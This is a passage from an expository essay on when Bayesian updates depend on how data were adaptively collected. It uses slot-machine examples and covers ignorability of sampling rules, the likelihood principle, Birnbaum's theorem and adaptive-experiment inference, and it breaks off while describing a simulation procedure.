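# When a Bayesian update depends on how the data were collected

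## How one event can support different conclusions

Bayesian updating uses Bayes' theorem to revise the probability of each hypothesis after learning a new fact. Introductory exercises usually assume that the experimenter settled the whole plan beforehand, such as flipping a coin a hundred times and counting the heads. But many people collect data *adaptively*, meaning that each step depends on earlier results. A doctor running a trial may send more patients to the treatment that has done best so far, and a news site may show a headline more often because readers keep clicking on it.

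If someone updating on adaptive data sees the complete record, they can ignore how the collector chose what data to collect. If they learn only one fact about the record, such as which treatment the doctor tried next, they usually need to know the collector's method too, because the same fact can support a hypothesis under one method and count against it under another. An example with two slot machines shows both cases.

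### Two machines, one fact

Two machines, A and B, are each independently good or bad with equal probability. A good machine pays out with probability 0.8 on every play, and a bad one with probability 0.2. A player tries A in round 1. An observer who cannot see the payouts then learns only that the player used A again in round 2.

How likely is it now that A is good? The observer cannot work this out without knowing how the player picks machines. Suppose the player is one of these:

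- The loyal player uses A every time, whatever happens.
- The win-chaser uses A again only after a success, and moves to B after a failure.
- The inspector uses A again only after a failure, and moves to B after a success.

People who test equipment often behave like the inspector. They stop testing a unit once it passes, but give it a second test if it fails, in case the failure was a fluke.

Suppose a player tries machine A on 1,000 evenings, each with a fresh pair of machines. A is good on about 500 evenings, and the first play succeeds on 400 of those. A is bad on the other 500, and the first play succeeds on only 100. The loyal player returns to A every evening, so the observer's probability that A is good stays at 0.5. The win-chaser returns only after a success, which happens on 500 evenings. A is good on 400 of them, so the probability is 0.8. The inspector returns only after a failure,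 which also happens on 500 evenings, but A is good on only 100 of them, so the probability is 0.2.

So the same fact about round 2 can leave the observer's belief about A unchanged, make them fairly confident that A is good, or make them fairly confident that A is bad, depending on who was in the room. This affects which machine the observer should play next. Nobody has tried B, so it still has an even chance of being good, and a play on it succeeds with probability 0.5. A play on A succeeds with probability 0.68 if the person in the room was a win-chaser (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 0.32 if it was an inspector. The observer should therefore play A in the first case and B in the second.

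### The same calculation with Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem does this counting in one line. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before learning something, here 0.5 for "A is good". The *posterior* is its probability afterwards. The *likelihood* is the probability of what the observer learned, worked out separately under each hypothesis. When there are two hypotheses, the theorem is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other:

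posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, writing E for the thing learned,

P(good | E) / P(bad | E) = [P(good) / P(bad)] × [P(E | good) / P(E | bad)].

The vertical bar means "given". Odds of *o* to 1 correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*), so odds of 4 to 1 correspond to 4/5. The prior odds here are 1 to 1, so the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio.

| Player | P(uses A again), A good | P(uses A again), A bad | Likelihood ratio | Posterior that A is good |
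|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal player | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Win-chaser | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Inspector | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 0.2 |

The prior and the machines are the same in every row, and the player's habit enters only through the likelihood. That habit is a *sampling rule*, the procedure for deciding, from what has happened so far, what to observe next and when to stop. Machine learning writers tend to call it an algorithm or a policy, and people who run trials call it a design. The win-chaser and the inspector both follow adaptive rules, while the loyal player's rule does not depend on results.

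"The player used A again" is an example of an *event*, meaning any fact about what happened that leaves more than one course of events possible. With the loyal player, the two plays on A could have been two successes, two failures, or one of each in either order. With the win-chaser, only the two possibilities that begin with a success remain, and with the inspector, only the two that begin with a failure. What an observer can infer about the first payout from this event therefore depends on the player's rule.

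### When the observer sees everything

Suppose the observer now sees the payouts as well. The player used A twice, and it succeeded both times. This is the *full history*, the ordered list of all choices and outcomes. A good machine succeeds twice with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a bad one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The likelihood ratio is 16, and the posterior probability that A is good is 16/17, or about 0.94.

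The ratio of 16 holds for the loyal player and the win-chaser. It also holds for a player who, after a success, stays with A nine times in ten and otherwise leaves it. The probability of the whole history is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.576 if A is good and 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036 if A is bad, and the ratio is still 16. The 0.9 cancels because the player sees only the payouts, so the chance of staying after a success is the same whether A is good or bad. The player's choice probabilities cancel in the same way in histories of any length. The inspector never plays A straight after A succeeds, so an inspector cannot produce this history.

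Both the inspector and the loyal player can produce a failure on A followed by a success on A. In both cases the odds are 0.2 × 0.8 against 0.8 × 0.2, which is even, so the posterior is 0.5. The distant observer, who heard only that the player returned to A, needed to know which player it was, and reached a posterior of 0.5 for one and 0.2 for the other. This difference disappears once the payouts are known.

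A sampling rule is *ignorable* when leaving it out of the update does not change the posterior. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, Slivkins (2019) studies bandit problems, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Slivkins proves that the posterior from a full history is the same for every algorithm that could have produced that history. However, the posterior can depend on the algorithm for someone who learns only that some event occurred, or who sees only some of the rounds.

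*Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning* (2013) relies on this result for problems in which an action can also change the state of the world, and explicitly requires that the prior not depend on the policy. In the casino, this means that learning which rule the player follows must not by itself change the probability that A is good. The condition would fail if, for example, loyal players were mostly people with a tip from the manufacturer. Their loyalty would then be evidence about A before anyone pulled a lever, and the observer would have to take it into account even after seeing every payout.

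### What would the observer have learned otherwise?

Events like "used A again" occur in clinical trials. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the US drug regulator and its international counterparts, describes a trial that revises its number of patients partway through, using a formula based on the treatment effect estimated so far. The interim results are confidential, but anyone who knows the formula and the new number of patients can work backwards to the estimate. Regulators worry that doctors and patients who believe the treatment is doing badly may enrol more slowly or drop out, which can spoil the trial.

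The guideline suggests two remedies, and each acts on a different part of the calculation above. One is a coarse formula, with only a few possible trial sizes, so that a wide range of interim results leads to the same number. Hearing the number then narrows things down much less. The other is to keep the details of the formula in a confidential document, which leaves outsiders with the event but without the rule they would need to interpret it. (The guideline counts a design as adaptive only if the investigators planned the possible changes before the trial began. A change that someone improvises after a surprising result falls outside the definition, and there may be no written rule for it at all.)

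How a fact reaches the observer can matter as much as the rule that produced it. The loyal player will use A in round 2 no matter what. The observer has gone home, but a friend still in the casino will phone to say "they're on A again" if the first play succeeded, and otherwise will not phone. The observer already knew the player would return to A, so the content of the message adds no information. But the call itself is evidence, because the friend makes it with probability 0.8 if A is good and 0.2 if A is bad. A call raises the posterior probability that A is good to 0.8, and an evening without one should lower it to 0.2. The friend is following a *reporting rule*, also called a protocol, which determines what an observer hears in each possible case.

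*Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) distinguishes learning that something is true from being told it, which can carry more information. Grünwald and Halpern recommend listing everything the informant might have said in each circumstance, with its probability, and then applying Bayes' theorem to that fuller list. They add that this is often hard, because the story may not fix the probabilities and the person updating may not see the need for the list until the message has arrived. The problem arises, they note, whether probabilities are understood as frequencies over 1,000 evenings or as degrees of belief.

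Readers of a report of results need to ask what they learned and what they would have learned had things gone otherwise. People skip the second question. The loyal player could only return to A in round 2, so seeing that return is no evidence. The win-chaser could have moved to B, and the observer's probability would then have dropped to 0.2. The win-chaser's return to A is informative because a move to B was possible and was more likely with a bad machine.

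Whether an observer needs to know the sampling rule depends on how much of the player's history they see. An observer who sees every choice and payout doesn't need the rule, because it drops out of the update. One who sees the choices without the payouts, or only some of the rounds, generally does. Sometimes the observer learns only that the player left early. The right conclusion then depends on the *stopping rule*, the part of the sampling rule that determines when the player quits, since some players leave when they are ahead and others when they run out of money. A player might also describe the best of twenty evenings without mentioning the other nineteen. This is *selection*, which means choosing which results to report after seeing them.

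Evidence can also come from a choice made by someone who knows more than the observer. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks a door, and a game-show host who knows where the car is opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat. The host's choice of door can be evidence about where the car is, and its strength depends on what the host would have done if the car had been elsewhere.

In the last situation the observer does not know the rule. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) uses a die roll to illustrate the problem. An informant reports either that the result is among 1, 2, 3 and 4 or that it is among 3, 4, 5 and 6. On hearing the first report, most people would give each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. But if the informant chooses by tossing a fair coin whenever both reports would be true, the probability of a 3 is only 1/6, and the probability of a 1 is 1/3. A different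 way of choosing can give different probabilities, and the observer cannot tell from the report which one the informant uses. Likewise, if the observer across the casino has never met the player, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are all still possible answers for machine A.

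## With the full history, the sampling rule cancels

An observer who sees every play and every payout can leave the player's habits out of the update. We can show this for any number of options and rounds by writing the probability of a whole history as a product, with one factor for each choice and one for each outcome.

### Choice terms and outcome terms

Let θ (theta) stand for whatever the observer is uncertain about. In the casino it has four possible values: both machines are good, only A is, only B is, or neither is. A history H lists the options the player chose, a₁, a₂ and so on, and the outcome that followed each choice, r₁, r₂ and so on. In every round the player picks an option in light of what has happened so far, and then the option produces an outcome. So

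P(H | θ) = choice terms × outcome terms, where

choice terms = π(a₁) × π(a₂ | round 1) × … × π(aₜ | rounds 1 to t − 1)

outcome terms = p(r₁ | a₁, θ) × p(r₂ | a₂, θ) × … × p(rₜ | aₜ, θ).

π is the probability that a player following the sampling rule makes a particular choice after a particular run of results, and p is the probability that the chosen machine then gives a particular outcome. The choice terms do not contain θ, because the player doesn't know which machines are good and can only react to payouts. To get the posterior, the observer multiplies P(H | θ) by the prior for each value of θ and divides by the total over all values. The choice terms multiply the numerator and the total by the same number, so they cancel.

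Suppose A succeeds, then A fails, then B succeeds. Given these payouts, a win-chaser who starts on A will certainly make these choices, so the choice terms multiply to 1. A player who picks a machine by tossing a fair coin before every round makes the same choices with probability 1/8. Each of the four hypotheses has a prior of 1/4.

| Hypothesis | Outcome terms | P(H), win-chaser | P(H), coin-tosser | Posterior for either player |
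|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both good | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.128 | 0.016 | 0.4 |
| Only A good | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.032 | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| Only B good | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.128 | 0.016 | 0.4 |
| Neither good | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.032 | 0.004 | 0.1 |

Under every hypothesis, this history is one-eighth as likely with the coin-tosser, so the posterior is the same. A is good with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.8.

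Stopping is also a choice. If the player leaves after three rounds, the choice terms gain one more factor, the probability of leaving after those three results, and it cancels like the others. Some Bayesians dispute how far this settles the matter when experimenters stop early.

### The proof by induction

Slivkins proves the general result, Lemma 3.2 in the book, one round at a time.

Before the first round the history is empty, and the posterior is just the prior, whatever the algorithm. Now suppose the lemma holds for every history of t − 1 rounds. Take a history H of t rounds and split it into its first t − 1 rounds, H′, and its last round, in which the player chose a and got r. Given H′, the probability that θ has a certain value and that the last round goes this way is

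P(θ | H′) × p(r | a, θ) × π(a | H′).

The posterior after H is this expression divided by its sum over all values of θ. Since π(a | H′) is the same number in every term of the sum, it cancels:

P(θ | H) = P(θ | H′) × p(r | a, θ) / Σ P(θ′ | H′) × p(r | a, θ′), where the sum is over every value θ′.

Nothing on the right depends on the algorithm. The outcome probabilities are properties of the machines, and P(θ | H′) is the same for all algorithms because we assumed the lemma for shorter histories. So the lemma holds for t rounds and, by induction, for any number of rounds.

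An analyst can therefore pretend that the data came from whichever algorithm is easiest to think about. Slivkins uses the one that makes the same choices in the same order whatever the results, so a Bayesian can treat an adaptive history as if the choices had been fixed before the first play. The posterior after one batch of data can also serve as the prior for the next, and the analyst then no longer needs the original prior or the earlier history.

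### Order does not matter, and counts are enough

The outcome terms are multiplied together, so their order makes no difference. Slivkins's Corollary 3.3 is the formal statement that shuffling the rounds of a history leaves the posterior unchanged. This holds even when the player could not have produced the shuffled history. For example, a win-chaser who fails on A switches to B, so they could never record a failure on A, then a success on A, then a success on B. But these are the same three results as in the table, so they give the same posterior in this order.

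The observer therefore doesn't need the whole list. For options that either succeed or fail, the numbers of trials and successes on each option are a *sufficient summary*, meaning they give the same posterior as the full history. In the casino, each success on A multiplies the odds that A is good by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each failure divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, the odds after any history are 4 to the power of (successes minus failures).

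If a machine's success rate could be anything between 0 and 1, the outcome terms for that machine are θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ after s successes in n trials, where θ is now the success rate. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + n − s, and its average is (1 + s)/(2 + n). When the priors for different machines are independent, the analyst can update each machine separately, which saves a great deal of computing because the number of combinations of machine qualities grows exponentially with the number of machines.

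An observer who hears only the counts can't tell which of many possible orderings of the rounds occurred. The sampling rule still cancels if the counts cover every option, because all those orderings have the same outcome terms. If the observer hears only about A, the rule matters again when the number of plays on A depends on what happened on B.

### What has to be true for the rule to cancel

There are three conditions.

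The player's choices must depend only on the recorded history and on factors that aren't evidence about which machines are good. These factors can include coin tosses, a superstition about lucky numbers or absurd initial beliefs about the machines. But the record must include every informative thing the player reacted to. If the player heard machine A rattling and the record doesn't mention it, the probability of leaving A depends on whether A is good, so the choice terms contain θ.

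Outcomes must depend only on the chosen option and on θ. In a pain trial where patients know that the computer favours whichever drug is ahead, a patient who gets the favoured drug may feel encouraged and report less pain, and the outcome terms then depend on the sampling rule. Outcomes can also drift over time. If patients who join later are healthier, the choice terms still cancel, but the outcome terms must include the date of enrolment, and counts are no longer a sufficient summary. An analyst who leaves out the date will credit the healthier patients' better results to whichever drug the computer favoured late in the trial.

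The prior must not depend on the sampling rule, as it did for the loyal players who had a tip from the manufacturer. In *The Likelihood Principle*, Berger and Wolpert (1988) similarly require, when comparing experiments, that the choice of which one to run carry no information about θ, as when it is made by a coin toss. This condition can fail if experimenters choose based on what they already believe.

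### Rubin's version: unseen payouts as missing data

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin reached closely related conditions for when an analyst can ignore the process that made some data go missing. For Bayesian updating, the process is *ignorable* if two conditions hold. The data must be *missing at random*, which means that the probability of the gaps may depend on values the analyst can see but not on the missing ones. The parameters must also be *distinct*, which for a Bayesian means that the prior for θ is independent of the prior for the parameters that govern the gaps.

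To apply this to the casino, imagine that both machines have a payout ready in every round and that the player uncovers only one of them. The history from the table above then looks like this:

| Round | Payout on A | Payout on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | not seen |
| 2 | failure | not seen |
| 3 | not seen | success |

The win-chaser uncovered B in round 3 because A had failed in round 2, and that failure is in the table. The unseen payouts did not influence the choice, so they are missing at random. The same is true for any adaptive rule that reacts only to recorded results. If a casino clerk erases failures from the log, the erased payouts are not missing at random, because the clerk erased them for being failures.

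Rubin's condition on the parameters also explains why an observer with the full history doesn't have to know the player's rule. Let φ (phi) be the player's unknown probability of staying after a success. If φ and θ are independent in the prior, averaging the choice terms over the possible values of φ gives a number that is the same for every value of θ, so it cancels as before. The observer can learn a lot about φ from a long history, but doesn't need that information to learn about θ.

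Rubin gave a stricter condition for *frequentist* methods, which judge a procedure by how often it would go wrong over many repetitions of the experiment. The pattern of gaps must not depend on the visible values either. Adaptive rules break this condition by design, because they react to visible results.

### Nine heads and three tails

The best-known dispute about sampling rules involves a coin. Somebody tosses it, gets nine heads and three tails, and wants to know whether it favours heads. Berger and Wolpert compare two ways in which this could have happened. One experimenter planned to make exactly twelve tosses. Another planned to keep tossing until the third tail, which happened to come on the twelfth toss. If θ is the probability of heads, the probabilities of the result are

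- 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ with twelve planned tosses, and
- 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ when tossing until the third tail.

The numbers 220 and 55 count the possible orderings, and the second is smaller because the last toss has to be a tail. Neither number depends on θ, so both cancel, and with the same prior the two experimenters get the same posterior. If the prior is uniform, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 4, and the probability that the coin favours heads is about 0.954.

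A standard significance test gives a different result for each sampling rule. Its *p-value* is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as favourable to heads as the one observed. If the experimenter plans twelve tosses, the results that count are 9, 10, 11 or 12 heads, and their total probability is 299/4096, or about 0.073. If the experimenter tosses until the third tail, the results that count are 9 or more heads before that tail. This happens when the first eleven tosses include at most two tails, which has probability 67/2048, or about 0.033. Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. By that convention, only the experimenter who tossed until the third tail has found evidence of bias, even though both saw the same tosses.

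The posterior agrees with the *likelihood principle*, which holds that all the information about θ from an experiment lies in the likelihood function for the result that occurred, and that two results with proportional likelihood functions carry the same information. The factor of 4 between 220 and 55 therefore doesn't matter. Results that could have occurred but didn't, such as ten heads before the third tail, don't matter either. P-values conflict with the principle because they depend on such results.

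Bayesians can also break the principle if they let the prior depend on the plan. Harold Jeffreys recommended a formula for priors to use when the analyst has little prior information, and Berger and Wolpert point out that it gives different priors for the two coin experiments. The posterior mean is about 0.73 with twelve planned tosses and 0.76 with tossing until the third tail. The likelihoods are still proportional, so the whole difference comes from the prior.

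### Birnbaum's theorem

As Berger and Wolpert explain, the likelihood principle follows directly from Bayes' theorem, because the posterior depends on the experiment only through the likelihood function, as long as the prior doesn't depend on the experiment or the data. Someone who rejects priors can't use this argument. That is why Allan Birnbaum caused a stir in 1962 when he published a theorem deriving the principle from two ideas that many non-Bayesian statisticians found obvious.

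Under the *conditionality principle*, when chance decides which experiment is run, the evidence should depend only on the experiment that was run. Berger and Wolpert give the example of a researcher who tosses a coin to decide whether to send a sample to a laboratory in New York or one in California. If the sample goes to New York, the California laboratory should be irrelevant to the evidence. Under the *sufficiency principle*, two results give the same evidence about θ if they share a summary that keeps everything in the data that bears on θ.

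The proof for the coin begins by letting a second, fair coin choose the plan. Suppose the result is nine heads and three tails. By conditionality, the evidence is the same as if the chosen plan had been the only one available. Now consider a summary that merges "twelve planned tosses, nine heads" with "third tail, nine heads" and keeps every other result separate. Given the merged result, the probability that it came from the twelve-toss plan is 220/(220 + 55) = 0.8, whatever θ is. Knowing the plan therefore adds no information about θ, so the summary is sufficient and the two merged results are equally good evidence. Combining these steps, nine heads and three tails is the same evidence under either plan. The argument works for any two results with proportional likelihoods, so anyone who accepts both conditionality and sufficiency has to give up p-values as measures of evidence.

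Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, argued that Birnbaum's theorem leaves out a key hypothesis and is almost vacuous once it is added. As Peña and Berger (2017) describe the objection in *A note on recent criticisms to Birnbaum's theorem*, each principle directly links particular pairs of results, and the proof then chains these links. Evans thinks the chaining needs its own justification, since the results at the two ends may have no direct link. Peña and Berger answer that if evidence is a single thing assigned to each result, then equal evidence chains automatically, just as equal numbers do. They do concede part of Evans's case. A more general conditionality principle, which covers any feature of the data whose probabilities don't depend on θ, can leave frequentists with several features to condition on, different p-values for each, and no agreed way to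 choose.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo objected in 2014 that the proof uses sufficiency in a way frequentists need not accept. Her version, as Peña and Berger reconstruct it, applies sufficiency to the output of a method rather than to the conclusion a person reports. In the coin example, a method that averages over both plans gives a p-value of about 0.053 whichever plan came up, which satisfies sufficiency in Mayo's sense. The researcher follows conditionality and reports 0.073 or 0.033, depending on the plan used. Peña and Berger agree that the likelihood principle doesn't follow from these definitions. But they argue that Birnbaum's sufficiency principle always applied to the conclusions people report, and that reporting two numbers violates it.

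*Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (Lincovil Curivil and Patriota, 2026) verifies the theorem, at least for finite models, in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. It also shows that the general conditionality principle is enough by itself, because a chain of four conditionality steps can join any two results with proportional likelihoods. People can still dispute whether "the same evidence" should carry over along a chain, as equality does. I would focus on that question if I were trying to persuade a frequentist, but a Bayesian can stay out of the dispute because the posterior already behaves this way.

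### Why an event can still depend on the rule

It may look as though the casino observer, who drew opposite conclusions from "the player used A again" for a win-chaser and an inspector, breaks the likelihood principle. But the principle applies only when the likelihoods are proportional, and here they are not. The probability of an event is a sum over all the histories that fit it:

P(E | θ) = Σ (choice terms of H) × (outcome terms of H), with the sum running over every history H in E.

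The choice terms now weight the different histories in a sum, so they no longer cancel. The likelihood of the event therefore depends on the rule, and an observer who follows the likelihood principle should reach different conclusions for the two players.

### Planning, coverage and false positives

A sampling rule that cancels once the data are in can still matter a great deal beforehand. Berger and Wolpert give an example with two experiments that can each produce the result 1, 2 or 3, where θ is either 0 or 1. In one experiment, result 1 has probability 0.90 if θ is 0 and 0.09 if θ is 1. In the other, the probabilities are 0.26 and 0.026. Result 1 favours θ = 0 by ten to one in both, and the ratios for results 2 and 3 match as well. But if θ is 0, a researcher who concludes that θ is 0 after result 1 and 1 otherwise will be wrong 10% of the time with the first experiment and 74% of the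 time with the second. Anyone choosing between them should prefer the more informative experiment, even though result 1 is equally strong evidence in both.

Adaptive rules also bias simple averages. Suppose a win-chaser plays two rounds, starting on A, and A is good, with a true success rate of 0.8. With probability 0.2 the first play fails, the player leaves, and A's observed success rate is 0. With probability 0.16 A succeeds and then fails, for a rate of 0.5, and with probability 0.64 it succeeds twice, for a rate of 1. The average observed rate is 0.72, which is below the true rate because a player who leaves after an early failure doesn't return to collect results that could offset it.

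The posterior is correct here. Over 1,000 evenings, A fails on its first try on 500 and is good on 100 of those. It succeeds and then fails on 160, and is good on 80. It succeeds twice on 340, and is good on 320. The shares of evenings on which A is good are 0.2, 0.5 and about 0.94, which equal the posteriors from the full histories. This match is guaranteed over many evenings when the machines vary as the prior describes. It isn't guaranteed over a long run of evenings with one fixed machine, which is the guarantee frequentists ask for.

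The gap shows up in interval estimates. A 95% *credible interval* is a range that contains θ with posterior probability 0.95. Its frequentist *coverage* is the share of repeated experiments, all with the same true θ, in which the range contains it. With large samples collected in a fixed way, coverage is usually close to 95% because, under the mild conditions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the usual frequentist estimate and the choice of prior stops mattering.

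Du, Nair and Janson (2025), in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data*, proved that the posterior settles in the same way for several kinds of adaptive data. However, correct coverage does not always follow, because the usual estimate may no longer be normally distributed over repeated experiments. They simulated Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the posterior probability that it is the best one, using two options and two batches of 10,000 observations. The 95% credible interval for the difference between the options had the right coverage except when the difference was close to zero, where coverage was too high for some true differences and too low for others. These errors have to balance out when averaged over the prior, so they don't contradict the Bayesian guarantee, but Du and colleagues warn practitioners not to treat such intervals as valid in the frequentist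 sense. The prior can also matter for a long time, since efficient algorithms rarely try the options that look bad.

Significance tests have a similar problem. Li, Rafferty and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery*, show that the likelihood ratio between two fully specified hypotheses doesn't depend on the algorithm, for the reason given above. But the algorithm does affect how often the ratio passes a given threshold by chance. In one simulation with two identical options, an ordinary test with an intended false positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of 10.8%. They correct this by simulating the algorithm on identical options and setting the threshold from the results, which brought the rate down to 4.9%. A frequentist therefore needs to know the algorithm even when the full history is available.

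### Estimating the prior from many adaptive experiments

The cancellation is useful to companies that run many adaptive experiments and want to pool the results. The fashion retailer ASOS ran 78 online experiments between 2019 and 2020 and has not published the rules it used to stop them. In *Empirical Bayes for Compound Adaptive Experiments*, Adusumilli, Gu and Tao (2026) analysed the 61 that compared a single treatment with a control. They used *empirical Bayes*, which estimates the prior from the data, in this case from the spread of effects across experiments.

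The likelihood principle takes the prior as given, so it doesn't immediately follow that an analyst can estimate one without knowing the stopping rules. Adusumilli and colleagues show that this works if the analyst picks the prior that makes all the data most probable, an approach called g-modeling. For a candidate prior G, the probability of one experiment's data is

c(data) × the average over G of the ordinary normal likelihood.

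The factor c contains the stopping rule but not G, so it doesn't affect which prior fits best. The analyst can use standard software as though every sample size had been fixed in advance. For the ASOS data, the estimated distribution of effects seems to have thick tails, meaning that unusually large effects are more common than in a normal distribution, though 61 experiments is a small sample.

Another common approach, f-modeling, calculates each posterior average directly from the distribution of observed results, without estimating the prior. That distribution does depend on the stopping rule. For example, if a company stops experiments once an effect looks large, the rule will influence where the observed effects cluster, and f-modeling can then give biased answers.

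CLOSE, a recent method, fails for another reason. It allows the true effect to be related to the sample size, which makes sense if the sample sizes were fixed beforehand. But in an adaptive experiment, the sample size depends on the results, so treating it as separate information means updating twice on the same data. The estimates then stay too close to the noisy raw averages.

Even g-modeling requires data on everything the stopping rule depended on. Adusumilli and colleagues work with the differences between treatment and control and assume that the decision to stop depended only on past differences. If a company also looked at the level of sales in each group, its decision to stop could carry evidence about the effect beyond what the differences contain.

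## With only part of the history, the sampling rule counts

An observer who learns only that some event happened, such as "the player used A again", can work out what they would believe after each history that fits the event and then average those beliefs. The sampling rule determines how much weight each history gets in the average.

### The posterior as a weighted average

Let c(H) stand for the choice terms of a history H, and o(H | θ) for its outcome terms. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the event E gives

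P(θ and E) = P(θ) × Σ c(H) × o(H | θ), with the sum running over every history H in E.

Now let m(H) be the average of the outcome terms over the prior. This is how probable the payouts in H are, given the choices, for someone who doesn't know which machines are good. By Bayes' theorem,

P(θ) × o(H | θ) = m(H) × P(θ | H),

where P(θ | H) is the full-history posterior, which is the same for every rule. Putting this into the sum and dividing by P(E), which equals Σ c(H) × m(H), gives

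P(θ | E) = Σ w(H) × P(θ | H), where w(H) = c(H) × m(H) / P(E).

The weight w(H) is the probability that H is what actually happened, given the event. The weights add up to 1, and the sampling rule enters the formula only through them.

Four histories fit "the player used A again". For the history with two successes, m(H) is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.34, and the other rows use the same calculation.

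| Payouts on A | Posterior that A is good | m(H) | Weight, loyal player | Weight, win-chaser | Weight, inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 16/17 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Success, failure | 1/2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Failure, success | 1/2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Failure, failure | 1/17 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.68 |
| **Weighted average** | | | **0.5** | **0.8** | **0.2** |

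For the win-chaser, the choice terms are 1 in the two rows that begin with a success and 0 in the other two. P(E) is then 0.34 + 0.16 = 0.5, so the weights are 0.68 and 0.32. The posterior is 0.68 × 16/17 + 0.32 × 1/2 = 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, which matches the direct calculation with Bayes' theorem.

Real players are less consistent. Suppose someone returns to A nine times in ten after a success and three times in ten after a failure. All four histories now get some weight (0.51, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.17), and the posterior is 0.65.

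Probability theorists call this averaging the *tower property*. *ReCAP* (2026) applies it to a classifier that checks features of an image one at a time and may stop before it has checked them all. The posterior from the features checked so far is the average of the posteriors that the whole images would give. A companion formula gives the average squared distance between the partial posterior and the full one. This distance equals the average reduction in uncertainty from seeing the full information, where uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. An observer who has heard that a win-chaser returned to A has an uncertainty of 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. Seeing the payouts as well would reduce it to about 0.235 on average, so the observer still has a fair amount to learn from them.

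### Slivkins's two counterexamples

Slivkins warns readers not to take the cancellation for granted and gives two examples where it fails. Both translate easily to the casino.

The first example conditions on an arbitrary event. It adds a third machine, C, with the same odds of being good, and the player makes a single play. The observer hears that the player won and that the machine was A or B. If this player always starts with A, the win must have been on A, so the probability that A is good rises to 0.8 and B stays at 0.5. If the player always starts with B, B rises to 0.8 and A stays at 0.5. If the player picks one of the three machines at random, the win is equally likely to have been on A or B, so each has a 0.65 probability of being good.

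The sampling rule's effect is easier to miss in the second example, because the observer sees part of the history in complete detail. They miss round 1, then watch the player use A in round 2 and win. If the player is loyal, this counts as one success on A, which multiplies the odds by 4 and gives a posterior of 0.8. A win-chaser who began on A would use it again in round 2 only after winning round 1, so the observer has in effect learned of two successes, and the posterior is 16/17. An inspector who began on A would use it again only after a failure, which offsets the success in round 2 and gives 0.5.

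Slivkins compares a player who began on A with one who began on B. Both use A in round 2 only if round 1 was a success. For the player who began on B, the unseen success was on B, so the posterior is 0.8 for A and also 0.8 for B, even though the observer never saw anyone play B.

The same problem arises for an analyst who has only the last month of an adaptive experiment's log, because every choice in that month reflects earlier results. If the analyst's prior is already the posterior from the earlier data, the choices add no information and the sampling rule cancels out of the update. If the earlier data are lost, the analyst has to average over what they might have been, and that average depends on the rule.

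### When the rule still drops out

An event can leave several histories open without making the rule matter. This happens in two situations.

If every history in the event has the same posterior, it makes no difference how the observer weights them. For example, "one success and one failure on A, in some order" covers two histories, and both give 1/2. The same holds for sufficient summaries.

In the other case, the two rules' choice terms are proportional across the histories in the event. For example, the choice term is 1 in all four rows of the table for the loyal player, and 1/2 in all four for someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to return to A. Dividing by P(E) removes the 1/2, so the weights are identical. The observer doesn't need to know how often the player returns to A, only that the payouts don't affect whether they return. Similarly, if a trial gives two patients in three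 the new drug whatever the results, someone who hears how many patients got each drug learns nothing about which is better.

Two sets of weights can also produce the same average by coincidence, but that agreement can disappear if the observer starts with a different prior.

### How far the rule can move the answer

The posterior given an event is an average, with positive weights, of the full-history posteriors in that event, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of them. For "the player used A again", these are 1/17 and 16/17.

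The observer can often narrow the range. The player decided to return to A before seeing the second payout, so that payout can't have influenced the decision. If the observer lists each history only up to the choice in round 2, there are two of them, one with a success and one with a failure, and their posteriors are 0.8 and 0.2. The win-chaser and the inspector reach these two limits, so no further narrowing is possible without knowing something about the rule. (What to do with such a range when the rule is unknown is a separate problem.)

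Sometimes the range is narrow enough to settle the question. Suppose the observer hears that the player used A exactly three times and won at least two of those plays. Two wins and a loss give odds of 4 to 1 that A is good, a probability of 0.8. Three wins give odds of 64 to 1, a probability of about 0.98. The probability that A is good is therefore at least 0.8 under any rule that depends only on recorded results.

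These limits hold for the probability of a hypothesis and for the posterior average of a quantity such as a success rate, but not for how certain the observer is. If the loyal player's friend reports only that the two payouts on A were the same, the player had either two successes or two failures. Seeing two successes would make the observer about 94% sure that A is good, and seeing two failures would make them about 94% sure that it isn't. Hearing only that the payouts matched leaves the probability that A is good at 0.5.

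### Simulating longer histories

With two machines and 20 rounds, there are 4²⁰ possible histories, which is over a trillion. Nobody wants to list them, but simulation gives the same answer:

1. Draw the unknown quantities from the prior. In the casino, this means deciding at random whether each machine is good.
2. Run the sampling rule on those machines, generating payouts as it goes.
3. Keep the run if the event occurred, and otherwise discard it.
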